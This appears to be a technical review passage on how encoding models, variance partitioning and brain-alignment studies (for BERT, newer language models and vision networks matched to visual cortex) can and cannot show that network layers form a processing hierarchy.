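$$R^2_{\text{unique}(y)} = R^2_{y,z} - R^2_{z}, \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{y} + R^2_{z} - R^2_{y,z}$$

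Suppose half the words in a text are nouns ($y$), half come right after an article ($z$), and the two properties agree for 90% of words, so their correlation is 0.8. One unit is 1 after an article and 0 otherwise, so it equals $z$. An encoding model with only $y$ explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the unit's variance. A model with only $z$ explains all of it, as does a model with both. The unique share of $y$ is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, the unique share of $z$ is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and the remaining 0.64 is shared. A probe on this unit would identify nouns with 90% accuracy, and a researcher could easily report that the layer encodes part of speech.

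Conditional probing with $z$ as the baseline would also find that the unit adds no information about nouns. But an encoding model handles many features at once and puts their contributions on one scale, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which single baseline matters.

The shared part is harder to interpret. A unit that adds $y$ and $z$ in equal amounts gives $R^2$ = 0.9 for either feature alone, so each has a unique share of only 0.1 and the remaining 0.8 is shared. Most of the unit's variance therefore can't be attributed to either feature specifically. The shared part can also be negative. For a unit that subtracts $z$ from $y$, each feature alone explains 0.1 of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so the shared part is 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. The only real solution is to choose inputs in which the features vary independently.

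Natural text doesn't offer such inputs for words and grammar, since most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. Shen and colleagues tried to separate the two in BERT, using fastText vectors to represent the words. At every layer, removing the word vectors hurt the encoding model's predictions more than removing the syntactic features did, but removing the syntactic features always hurt them somewhat. They concluded that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words explain. That may be right, but the syntactic features also included each word's position and the sentence's length. BERT's input vectors already contain position, so some of the effect attributed to syntax may have nothing to do with grammar.

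### Readable or already computed?

A linear probe can decode feature A of the four-pixel network (pixels 1 and 2 are both on) from the raw pixels, although no unit has computed it yet. An encoding model can distinguish the raw pixels from layer 1. Suppose all 16 images are equally frequent and the first feature set is the four pixel values. At the input, these values explain all the variance, so adding A gains nothing and its unique share is 0. At layer 1, the best weighted sum of the pixels explains two thirds of the variance of unit A, and adding feature A brings the total to 1, so its unique share is one third. The unique share becomes positive at the layer that computes A because no weighted sum of the pixels equals A.

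Unfortunately, the same model also credits layer 1 with a feature that the network computes only in layer 2. Feature B holds when exactly one of pixels 3 and 4 is on. The helper unit P, which checks whether both are on, satisfies

$$P = \tfrac12 (x_3 + x_4 - B)$$

for every image. Adding B to the pixels therefore raises the $R^2$ of unit P from two thirds to 1, the same gain as for A. If the investigator had listed P as a feature, B would have added nothing. Once the pixels are in the model, P and B are interchangeable, and the regression can't tell which of them the unit represents.

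Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the *feature fallacy*, the mistake of taking a model's success as evidence for its particular features when many other feature sets would make the same predictions. A ridge penalty reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it, and the fitted weights don't resolve it either. A feature with no information about a unit can get a large weight because it cancels unwanted variation in another feature, and an informative feature can get a weight near zero because the model uses a correlated feature instead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise interpreting how well whole models predict, and comparing several. Explaining a significant amount of variance is only weak evidence for a model, since even a bad model can do so if it has enough parameters.

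They wrote about brains, but their account of what encoding and decoding models can each show also applies to networks. A successful decoder reveals only the products of a computation. An encoding model can also serve as a model of the computation itself, because it runs in the same direction as the processing, from stimulus to response. But this applies only to encoding models that start from the raw stimulus. If the regression's inputs are labels supplied by a linguist, it skips a step the network would have to perform, getting from the words to the labels.

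Some of the unexplained variance in a brain recording is measurement noise, but a frozen network gives the same activations every time for the same input. Any variance the regression doesn't explain in a network must therefore come from features missing from the feature table, or from combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express.

### Rich feature sets and quiet features

An encoder's score also depends on how much the feature set contains. Ivanova and colleagues give the extreme example of a table listing every letter of every word, which would almost certainly predict a layer better than a table of syntactic labels but would offer little insight into what the layer represents. Testing on held-out inputs catches overfitting but not this problem, because the letters really do determine the activations. Shen and colleagues warn that their ranking of feature groups should be read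 cautiously because the groups differ in size and richness. Banded ridge regression, which Shimizu and colleagues use, gives each feature set its own penalty. This stops one setting of $\lambda$ from favouring a large set over a small one, but it can't make a coarse set of labels as informative as a fine one.

A second problem, which also affects RSA, is that a feature the network relies on may account for little of the variance in its activity. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature, the easy feature explained more of the variance, and this tended to be true even of individual units that carried information about the hard one. An analysis that sorts units by their dominant feature would therefore tend to misclassify them as units for the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted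 numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way would compute correct answers, but its internal activity would bear no visible relation to the numbers involved, so an encoding model built on those numbers would explain almost none of that activity.

The phonetic features in the speaker-identification model may be leftovers that no later step uses, or a small signal that one depends on. Their tiny share of the variance is consistent with both.

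### A network whose features are all known

Most of these difficulties come from not knowing the right features. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol. Fixed rules replace it with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on for five levels, until there are 32 tokens. The hidden symbols and tokens form a tree with 63 nodes. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next token until it did as well as possible, then regressed its activations at every layer and position on the values of all 63 nodes at once.

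In layer 1, the vector at position 2 encodes the parent of tokens 1 and 2, the symbol that generated them both, instead of its own token. In layer 2, the vector at position 4 encodes the grandparent, which covers tokens 1 to 4, and in layer 3 the vector at position 8 encodes the symbol that covers tokens 1 to 8. The pattern repeats along the sequence, which fits a network that works out one level of the tree per layer. However, the match between network layers and tree levels is weaker for layers 3 and 4 than for layers 1 and 2, and layer 3 already contains part of a symbol that was expected only in layer 4.

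This is some of the best evidence that an encoding regression can find stages when they exist. Because the table includes every node, a token can't get credit merely for correlating with its parent. However, two kinds of hierarchy coincide in the data, since each level of the tree takes another step to compute and covers twice as many tokens as the level below. The experiment also had the full list of hidden variables, which nobody has for English.

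### Predicting distances instead of units

A separate regression for each unit can nearly miss a feature that is spread thinly over many units. Suppose a layer has 768 units, as in the smaller BERT, and each unit averages 1 higher for past-tense sentences than for present-tense ones. Everything else about the sentence makes each unit vary independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 3. If half the sentences are in the past tense, tense explains only 2.7% of each unit's variance. A linear probe can add up the 768 small differences and, with enough training data, predict tense almost perfectly. Distances between sentences also add up these differences, so whether two sentences share a tense explains about 22% of the variance in their squared distance.

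Jalouzot and colleagues built their *metric-learning encoding models* on this idea. The model predicts how far apart two sentences are in a layer, given only the features on which they differ. In the simple version that they fitted to BERT, the predicted squared distance between sentences $s_i$ and $s_j$ is

$$\hat D_{ij}^2 = \sum_{f} w_f \, \mathbb{1}\big[f(s_i) \neq f(s_j)\big], \qquad w_f \ge 0$$

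so each feature on which the two sentences differ adds a fixed amount, and no feature can bring sentences closer together. Training chooses the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} \left(\hat D_{ij}^2 - D_{ij}^2\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_f w_f^2$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the measured distance. This is ridge regression on the table of distances (the layer's RDM), with one extra condition on the weights. The general version replaces the list of weights with a matrix, whose off-diagonal entries let the effect of one feature depend on another.

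To compare features, they shuffle one feature in held-out sentences and record how much the predictions get worse. This is the feature's *importance*. The shuffling is conditional, meaning it scrambles only the part of the feature that the others can't predict. Importance therefore excludes what the feature shares with the others, like the unique share in variance partitioning.

### What the distances show in BERT

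They wrote sentences from templates so that most features varied independently, and represented each sentence by BERT's vector for the marker token at the start of the input. The first four features in the table come from 522 very short sentences, and the fifth from 7,680 longer ones.

| Feature | Example of the contrast | Importance across the 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clause type | "He smiles" / "Who smiles?" | Highest of the four in every layer |
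| Subject type | "He smiles" / "The boy smiles" | Second |
| Tense | "He smiles" / "He smiled" | Rises in the middle, with a peak at layer 5 |
| Subject person | "He smiles" / "I smile" | Significant only from layer 7 on |
| Attachment site | Whether a "who" clause belongs to the subject or the object | Negligible at first, up by three orders of magnitude at layer 5 |

Two controls support the idea that training produced these profiles. In an untrained BERT, importance stayed about the same from layer to layer. In 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights, the features always had the same order of importance: clause type, subject type, tense, subject person. This isn't the order in which the features appear. Clause type, a property of the whole sentence, is the most important from the first layer on, and subject person, which can be identified from a single word, ranks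 last.

A linear probe showed none of this and decoded the main features almost perfectly from every layer. Jalouzot and colleagues present this as a sign that decoding is prone to false positives, but their test sentences probably made decoding very easy. In "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress", the relative clause modifies the subject and "who" is the third word. When the clause modifies the object, "who" is the sixth word. A probe can therefore identify the attachment site from the position of "who" alone, and BERT's first layer can pass that position on to the marker token. On sentences without this cue, the probe's accuracy might have improved with depth.

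A weight that rises while probe accuracy stays flat suggests, by the previous section's test, that the network is amplifying something the layer already contained. Alternatively, the early layers may contain only the cue, and BERT may compute the structure at layer 5. Both accounts predict the same pair of curves on these sentences, so the jump at layer 5 is evidence that something changes there but fairly weak evidence that the network first computes the structure there.

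The size of the jump also needs careful interpretation. Importance measures a feature's share of the variation in distances, so it can rise because other features shrink. For example, if number and tense vary independently across many sentence pairs, with weights of 9 and 1, tense accounts for 1/82 of the variance in squared distances. If a later layer shrinks the weight of number to 1, the share of tense rises to one half, though the weight of tense has not changed. And because the method measures the variance of squared distances, a feature's share grows roughly as the fourth power of its size. Other things equal, making a feature 5.6 times as large is enough to raise its importance about a thousandfold.

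The nested clusters follow from the same ranking. At layer 7, the longer sentences split first by whether the subject is singular or plural, then by attachment site, then by verb. The nesting first appears at layer 5, when the attachment site becomes more important. As the two-unit example showed, features of unequal size are enough to produce this nesting, so the clusters reflect the importance scores and add no evidence about which feature BERT computed first.

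The method also works on single units, which shows how widely BERT spreads these features. At every depth, the whole layer was easier to predict than a typical unit, but a selection of 10 to 100 units was the easiest to predict. From layer 4 on, the typical unit became harder to predict, while a growing minority became nearly as predictable as the layer. At layer 5, units fell into groups that each responded mainly to one feature. In the first version of the study, this specialisation mostly disappeared from layer 6 upward, but the 2025 version reports it in all layers, so how it varies with depth seems to depend on the details of the analysis. The warning from Lampinen's group applies here too, because a unit that responds mainly to tense may also carry a weaker signal that matters.

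### The middle layers of 43 newer models

BERT is an old, small model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. The revised version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to 43 models that read from left to right. These models come from ten families and have between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the families are transformers, including Llama, Qwen3 and Ministral, and the rest are state-space models and recurrent networks. The test sentences came from the relative-clause set, with 12 features that were almost uncorrelated.

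The model now maximises the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured distances instead of matching the distances themselves. This correlation compares only their ranks, which makes sense because the overall scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. The model also allows features to interact.

Across the 43 models, the correlation on held-out sentences was about 0.2 in the shallow and deep layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle layers. In many models, the two main syntactic features, attachment site and relative clause type, were most important in the middle layers. The team interprets this as consistent with earlier work that placed syntax there. Models from the same family had similar profiles even when their sizes differed greatly, and release date predicted similarity better than size or architecture type.

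Some of the rise and fall probably comes from where the team took the measurements. They used the vector of the final full stop, because a model that reads from left to right has access to the full sentence only at the last token. At the input, that vector is the same for every sentence, apart from any information about position. It can differ between sentences only after attention has brought in information from earlier words, so a low score in shallow layers may mean that little has arrived yet, even if the vectors of the words themselves already contain rich syntactic information. In the deepest layers, the vector has to predict what follows the full stop, and the type of relative clause in the sentence is of little use for that. Using all the tokens would avoid the problem, but when the team tried this, the identities of particular words dominated the distances.

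Much of the variance is unexplained even in the best layers. A rank correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance in the ranks, and 0.5 to a quarter. The rest could come from features outside the list of 12, including some that a linguist wouldn't think to write down. Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a small group of units could compute a feature perfectly even if the feature barely affected the distances in the layer.

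### Which kind of hierarchy?

The evidence for a *compositional* hierarchy is mixed. The network trained on tree-structured data supports it well, because its deeper symbols need more steps and appear in later layers. In BERT, the late rise of the attachment site also fits, since it concerns the structure of the sentence. The other features don't appear in order of complexity. Tense peaks before subject person becomes significant, though neither seems to need more nonlinear steps than the other. The contrast between questions and statements dominates from the start.

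The evidence for an *integration* hierarchy is stronger. In the tree data, later layers encode symbols that cover longer stretches of the input, and the information that reaches the final full stop has to come from increasingly far back. Cagnetta and Acevedo found a related pattern in ordinary text. In models such as Gemma 2 9B, activations at distant positions resemble each other more in deep layers than in shallow ones. The features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts) finds in deeper layers also stay active over longer spans. This suggests that later layers hold slowly changing properties such as topic, though these properties need not take more steps to compute.

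None of these experiments tests an *entailment* hierarchy, and an encoding model fitted to a later unit cannot test one. In the four-pixel example, one network computed C from A, and another computed the same C from four units that never represent A. Unit C has the same activation in both networks for every image, so any encoding model fitted to it gives identical results. Fitting layer 1 does distinguish the networks, because when the table includes the pixels, A has a unique share in that layer only in the first network. If an encoding model shows no trace of the supposed ingredient in the earlier layer, that is therefore evidence against a dependence. If the ingredient is there, the investigator still has to change it and see whether C changes.

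## Does matching layers to brain areas show a hierarchy?

The encoding models so far predicted a network's activations from labels that a researcher supplied. Neuroscientists usually use the network's activations to predict brain activity instead, which gives another way to look for stages. The brain's visual areas come in a rough order, from V1, where neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to objects. If a network's early layers predict the early areas best and its late layers predict the late areas best, the network seems to go through the same stages.

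1. Show pictures to people or monkeys and record the responses in several areas. This gives one number per picture for each neuron or, in functional MRI (fMRI), for each voxel, a small block of tissue in which the scanner tracks blood oxygen.
2. Run the same pictures through a frozen network and save every layer's activations.
3. For each neuron or voxel, fit one ridge regression per layer and score it on pictures held out of the training.
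4. Assign the neuron or voxel to its best layer.
5. Average the layer numbers within each area, and check whether they rise in the order of the areas.

Researchers who match layers to brain areas don't have to decide which features are simple and which are abstract, because they use the order of the brain areas as the scale. But inferring a hierarchy in the network this way assumes that the areas themselves form a hierarchy, and that a layer predicts an area best because the two compute similar features. Both assumptions have turned out to be weaker than they seem.

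### The match between depth and cortical order

The first influential result came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They then tested thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Networks that classified objects better also predicted IT responses better, although the search for good classifiers used no brain data.

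The selected network had four layers. The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, and each layer below it explained less. The third layer was best for V4, at 51.7%. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the object categories predicted IT significantly worse than the network and explained practically nothing in V4, so shared knowledge of categories doesn't fully explain the match. The V4 result is more striking because nobody selected the third layer to resemble V4. The matching order of layers and areas is weaker evidence, because two areas can be ordered in only two ways.

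Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used more brain areas and an eight-layer image classifier. Their fMRI data came from one person who viewed 1,870 greyscale photographs, 120 of which they kept for testing. In the table, LOC is the lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects.

| Area | Mean best layer (of 8) | Correlation between predicted and measured responses |
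|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, compared network layers with the timing of brain responses as well as their location. Fifteen people looked at 118 images during fMRI and during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. They used RSA instead of regression, comparing the RDM of each layer of an eight-layer classifier with the RDM of the brain at each moment. Deeper layers tended to match best at later moments. The correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was 0.35, which is clearly above zero but far from a strict ordering. In the fMRI data, low layers matched only the back of the brain, and high layers also matched areas further forward.

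Many groups have since found similar patterns. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that a middle layer best matches V4 and a later one best matches IT. *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* reverses the regression, predicting a network's activations from the fMRI activity of five people, and again finds that higher layers are easier to predict from higher areas. In 2026, *STSBench*, which concerns a different visual pathway, cited the alignment as an established result.

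Claims about a "best layer" need caution for two reasons. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, the published version of the MEG study, notes that the layers' RDMs correlate with each other, so a match with one layer is partly a match with its neighbours. In the five-person study, the pattern of accuracy across layers changed when the researchers measured error size instead of correlation, so they compared areas within a layer and not layers with each other.

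### The noise ceiling

Unlike a frozen network, a brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture. No model can predict that variation from the picture, so a perfect model would still score below 1. The highest possible score is the *noise ceiling*. If the picture-driven part of a response has variance $\sigma_s^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, and researchers average over $k$ showings of each picture, the ceiling on $R^2$ is

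$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 / k}$$

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the ceiling on $R^2$ is 0.25 for one showing and 0.5 for the average of three. A model that reaches an $R^2$ of 0.2 on the three-showing averages has explained 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the explainable variance. Yamins and colleagues report percentages corrected in this way.

Researchers don't know the two variances in advance, so they estimate the ceiling from repeated showings. One method splits the repetitions into two halves and averages each half. The correlation between the halves is a lower bound on the ceiling, because both halves contain noise, whereas a perfect model's predictions would contain none. The correlation between one half and the average of all the repetitions is an upper bound, because that average includes the half's own noise. If each half has as much noise variance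 as signal variance, the lower bound is 0.50, the upper bound is 0.87, and a perfect model would correlate 0.71 with one half.

The correction itself adds noise. In the macaque data, with V4 matched to a middle layer, the corrected correlation for V4 was 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.30. With that much spread, some electrodes probably had corrected values above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

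Dividing by the noise ceiling makes scores comparable across areas, but it can't change which layer is best for a voxel, because every layer's score is divided by the same number. Noise can still create a gradient across areas. For a very noisy voxel, picking the best of eight layers is almost random, and random picks average 4.5. Suppose that every voxel really matched layer 2 best, but that the pick was random for 10% of the voxels in V1 and 60% of those in LOC. The average best layer would be 2.25 in V1 and 3.5 in LOC, and the areas would appear to form a hierarchy.

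A similar effect may have contributed to Güçlü and van Gerven's result. Their prediction accuracy was lower for voxels assigned to higher layers, and it tracked the voxels' signal-to-noise ratio. However, they kept only the 13% of voxels that at least one layer predicted above chance, and the LOC average of 4.9 is higher than random assignment with equal odds for each layer would give, so noise is probably only part of the explanation. The odds might not be equal, though. The last three layers have between 1,000 and 4,096 units and the first has 131,424, and regressions on such different numbers of units may not go wrong equally often.

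### Networks without useful training

The control with random weights is as useful here as it is for probes. Cichy and colleagues compared an untrained copy of their network with copies trained in four ways.

| Network | Correlation between layer number and time of best match to MEG |
|---|---|
| Trained to classify objects | 0.35 |
| Trained to classify scenes | 0.44 |
| Trained on photographs with random labels | about 0 |
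| Trained on noise images with random labels | about 0 |
| Untrained | −0.6 |

All five networks significantly resembled the brain's activity. In V1, the untrained network matched the fMRI data better than the network trained on objects, though it did worse in IT. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything, at least for V1. The order in which layers match brain areas is better evidence, since it ran in the expected direction only after training on real categories.

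Results from macaque neurons are similar. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many tasks, accounting for the scale of the input image. V4 usually matched a later layer than V1. But both areas matched the same layer in the untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. This is good evidence that the order depends on what a network has learned, but it doesn't show that the network learned the later features from the earlier ones.

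### Scoring the match

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, turned the layer-to-area match into a single number and compared 29 image classifiers. Their fMRI data came from three people who viewed 1,250 photographs, and they divided the visual cortex into V1, V2, V3, V4 and one region for everything higher. For each unit in a network, they found the area whose activity best predicted it. The score is the rank correlation, over all units, between a unit's layer number and the position of its best area. They computed a second score in the opposite direction, predicting voxels from units, and averaged the two.

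Suppose a network has two layers and a brain has two areas. If 70% of the units in each layer match the expected area, the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Using one person's brain to predict another's gave a score of 0.59, which Nonaka and colleagues treat as the upper limit.

| Network | Accuracy on 1,000 object classes | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a plain chain of eight layers | 57% | 0.42 |
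| CORnet-S, with layers named after visual areas | 75% | 0.41 |
| Inception-v1, with parallel branches | 70% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152-v2, with residual connections | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large, with both | 83% | 0.17 |

Across all 29 networks, the score correlated −0.73 with classification accuracy. Nonaka and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted individual brain areas, and this correlated positively with classification accuracy, at 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for the higher region. Better classifiers therefore tended to predict these areas better, even though their layers matched the brain's order less closely.

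Residual networks can have stages despite their low scores. Using linear probes, Alain and Bengio found that object classes became steadily easier to read out through the blocks of ResNet-50. In ResNet-152-v2, the best-matching area moved back and forth between V1 and V3 as depth increased. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that the residual connections carry activity resembling the early areas into later layers. If so, a transformer's residual stream should also blur the match between layers and brain areas, whatever its layers compute.

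A brain-like order may have some practical value. According to *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024), networks with this order forget less of their original training after fine-tuning. But the two versions of Nonaka and colleagues' score correlate only 0.54 across networks, so the ranking of any one network is rough.

### How much of the picture a unit covers

Nonaka and colleagues also changed one architectural detail at a time and retrained the networks. In a seven-layer network, they varied the sixth layer's filter width from one position to six. At a width of six, each unit takes input from the whole layer below. As the filters widened, the score rose and the layer's best match moved further up the visual cortex.

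Receptive field size is a serious confound for the classic inference from matching layers and brain areas to a hierarchy of features. Neurons in later visual areas have larger receptive fields, so they respond to a larger part of the picture, and the same is true of units in later layers of a convolutional network. A late layer could match a late area because both have large receptive fields, even if neither computes anything more complex than the earlier stages do. The match would then be evidence only of an integration hierarchy. Widening a layer's filters to test this also gives the layer more weights to train, so the experiment doesn't isolate width perfectly.

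One remedy is to give every voxel its own window before comparing layers. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* used a separate experiment to find which part of the picture each point on the cortex responds to, then weighted AlexNet's activations by that window. It reports that the correspondence between layers and areas remained. Because the regression no longer has to learn which positions to pool, an early layer can compete with later ones to predict an area with large receptive fields.

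### Two networks trained on the same brains

St-Yves and colleagues tested whether a network needs a hierarchy to predict activity in the visual areas. They trained networks directly on fMRI data instead of using an image classifier. The data came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes, most of them three times. The networks learned to predict the responses of 29,597 voxels in V1 to V4.

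One network was a single chain of layers shared by all four areas. The other had four separate branches, each trained independently on one area. The model for each voxel could use every layer of its chain or branch, with its own feature weights and its own window on the picture. Both networks could therefore have learned a hierarchy if it had helped.

The single-branch and multi-branch networks predicted brain activity about equally well. Each was the better predictor for about half of the voxels in V1 to V3, and the multi-branch network was better for 68% of those in V4. The multi-branch network had many more weights, but neither design had a clear advantage when St-Yves and colleagues equalised their capacity. On average across the eight people, the single-branch network predicted 80% of voxels better than an AlexNet-based model did, so these were strong models by the standards of the field.

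St-Yves and colleagues then tested separately for the three kinds of hierarchy.

- For a compositional hierarchy, they measured how much accuracy depended on the lower half of the layers. If V4 needs more nonlinear steps than V1, the lower half should matter less for V4.
- For an entailment hierarchy, they froze the features learned for one area and trained a new readout for another. If V1's features are ingredients of V4's, then features learned for V4 should also serve for V1, but the reverse should fail. An index of 1 means that the results follow this pattern exactly, and 0 means that there is no such asymmetry.
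- For an integration hierarchy, they compared the sizes of the voxels' windows.

| Test | AlexNet | Single-branch network | Multi-branch network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique contribution of the lower layers | falls from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4 | falls in the same way | about 75% in V1 to V3, over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Windows grow from V1 to V4 | yes | yes | yes |

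Only the growth in receptive field size appears in all three. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that this explains the classic match between layers and brain areas. In their account, a single chain of layers puts the areas with large receptive fields in its deep layers, which also produces the other two kinds of hierarchy, even though prediction doesn't require them.

This is probably the strongest evidence against inferring a hierarchy from a good fit. The two networks' predictions were also highly correlated with each other, more so than either network's were with AlexNet's. It would be hard to tell from the predictions alone which network had stages.

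The result has limits, some of which St-Yves and colleagues point out. It shows that models don't need a hierarchy to predict V1 to V4 at the accuracy they currently reach (37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area). It doesn't show that the brain has no hierarchy. Removing V1 from a brain would silence V2 to V4, while removing the V1 branch from the network doesn't affect the other branches. St-Yves and colleagues also applied the entailment test to the brain activity itself and got an index of 0.0, but noise makes that figure hard to interpret.

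fMRI is also slow, so it mixes the first pass of activity through the visual areas with the feedback that follows. Recordings of neurons in the first moments after a picture appears might still require a hierarchical model. And the branches were less independent than they sound, because all of them started from the same two fixed layers, taken from an AlexNet trained to classify objects. Whatever simple features those layers compute, every branch had them for free. The experiment also stopped at V4, so it leaves open whether IT could do without a hierarchy.

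### Putting brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, objected to the regression score itself because two systems can share a lot of variance that neither uses for the task. Under the stricter test they proposed, if a layer corresponds to V4, V4's activity should be able to replace that layer's activity in the network.

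They trained a linear map from a brain area's activity to the activations of one layer of VGG-16, a network with 16 layers in a plain chain. For a new picture, they fed the mapped brain activity into that layer, ran the remaining layers without any image, and checked whether the network still named the right object. They used two sets of human fMRI data and one set of recordings from macaque neurons. The pictures shown to the macaques didn't fit VGG-16's categories, so for those data they measured how close the network's output came to its output for the actual image.

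Every area, including V1, worked best in a late layer, as did both V4 and IT in the macaque data. An ordinary regression analysis of the same macaque data gave the usual result, matching V4 to early layers and IT to late ones. The two methods disagree because most of the variance in an early area comes from simple properties of the picture, while the small part that helps to recognise objects resembles activity in a late layer.

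Sexton and Love think that this small part arrives by feedback from IT. To test this, they split the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond steps and checked which area's past helped predict the other's future. For overall firing, V4 predicted IT first, but for the ability to drive the network to the right output, IT predicted V4 first. This fits the feedback account well, though one area's past can also help predict another's future when a third area drives both.

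One objection is that early layers are hard to imitate. VGG-16's first layer has over three million activations, and an fMRI recording of V1 captures only a tiny fraction of that detail. A late layer is much easier to imitate because the translated activity only has to fall on the right side of a few category boundaries. Sexton and Love reply that if recordings are too poor to replace an early layer, they also can't support the claim that the brain area corresponds to that layer. They add that VGG-16 tends to remove noise injected into its layers instead of amplifying it, and that their method does pick early layers when the source is an image rather than a brain.

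The first reply is fair, but it counts against the classic inference as much as it defends theirs. The last one is less convincing, because an image has all the detail that a brain recording lacks. Their results show that early areas contain usable information about object category, but not that V1 would still match a late layer best if the recordings were much better.

Late areas also carry information about simple features. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that the orientation of a stimulus can be read from fMRI activity in every macaque area from V1 to IT, and that the top layers of image networks also contain units that respond to orientation. The areas seem to differ more in which features dominate their activity than in which features they contain. Regression and RSA mostly measure which features dominate, both in the brain and inside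 a network.

### Early layers and the first 150 milliseconds

*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight vision models, six convolutional networks and two transformers, with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Ten people had viewed 16,540 training images and 200 test images, with 80 showings of each test image to reduce noise.

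Baghel and colleagues found that all six convolutional networks predicted the EEG best from an early layer, with correlations between 0.636 and 0.654. In CORnet-S, for example, the layer named IT did worse than the layer named V2. These results don't contradict the classic match, because the scoring method probably favours early layers. Each layer's score was its highest correlation at any time in the recording, and the best layers all reached theirs between 60 and 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when the response comes largely from early visual areas.

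An earlier EEG study, *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks* (Greene and Hansen, 2018), found a similar imbalance. It reported that early layers best explained the first 200 milliseconds of activity at every electrode. Later activity still matched early layers at most electrodes, and matched the last layers only over the right rear of the head. The order in which layers match brain activity over time seems to depend a good deal on electrode location.

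The transformers' results depended mostly on how the researchers summarised each layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps one vector for each, plus one for the whole picture. With only the whole-picture vector, each transformer's best block reached 0.448. With all the patch vectors included, the best blocks reached 0.629 and 0.660. This increase is about ten times the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks.

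Baghel and colleagues propose that training to classify objects removes brain-like information from the deep layers of convolutional networks, while transformers keep it. One of their controls casts doubt on the classification explanation, because a convolutional network trained without category labels also declined in fit with depth in much the same way. Keeping every patch also gives the regression many more numbers and information about where things are in the picture, and either may explain the transformers' advantage in deep layers.

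### Language models fit best in the middle

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found that the middle layers match the brain best. In the language models, the best layer was 40% to 70% of the way through the network. If the classic inference carried over to language, we would expect the late layers to match the brain's highest language areas. The study tested six language models with up to 13 billion parameters and three speech models. It used fMRI data from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of English podcasts, and electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain, from nine people who had heard one 30-minute podcast.

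The last layer was always the best at predicting the next word but never the best at predicting the brain. This counts against the popular explanation that language models fit brain activity because both brains and models learn by predicting the next word. Cheng and colleagues found that a better guide to a layer's fit was its *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions, possibly curved, along which its activation vectors vary. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Across all the models' layers, intrinsic dimension correlated 0.72 with how well a layer predicted fMRI and 0.43 with how well it predicted ECoG.

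The number of properties a layer encodes could confound the matching of layers to brain areas. Suppose a voxel responds to a mixture of 100 independent, equally important properties of a text. A layer that encodes 10 of them explains 10% of the voxel's variance, and a layer that encodes any 50 explains 50%. The second layer predicts the voxel better because it encodes more properties, so its higher score is little evidence that it sits at the same stage as the voxel.

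Cheng and colleagues tested this with random features. They gave each word a random vector, passed it through a random nonlinear map, and gradually raised the dimension. The fit to fMRI improved with each increase but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, while layers of trained models with a lower intrinsic dimension exceeded 0.1. High dimension alone therefore isn't enough, and the content of the features matters too. They conclude that high intrinsic dimension is a symptom of learning rich features of language. In Pythia 6.9B, a language model whose training snapshots are public, the peaks in dimension and brain fit also emerged together and ended up in the same layers, which wouldn't be expected if they came from the architecture alone.

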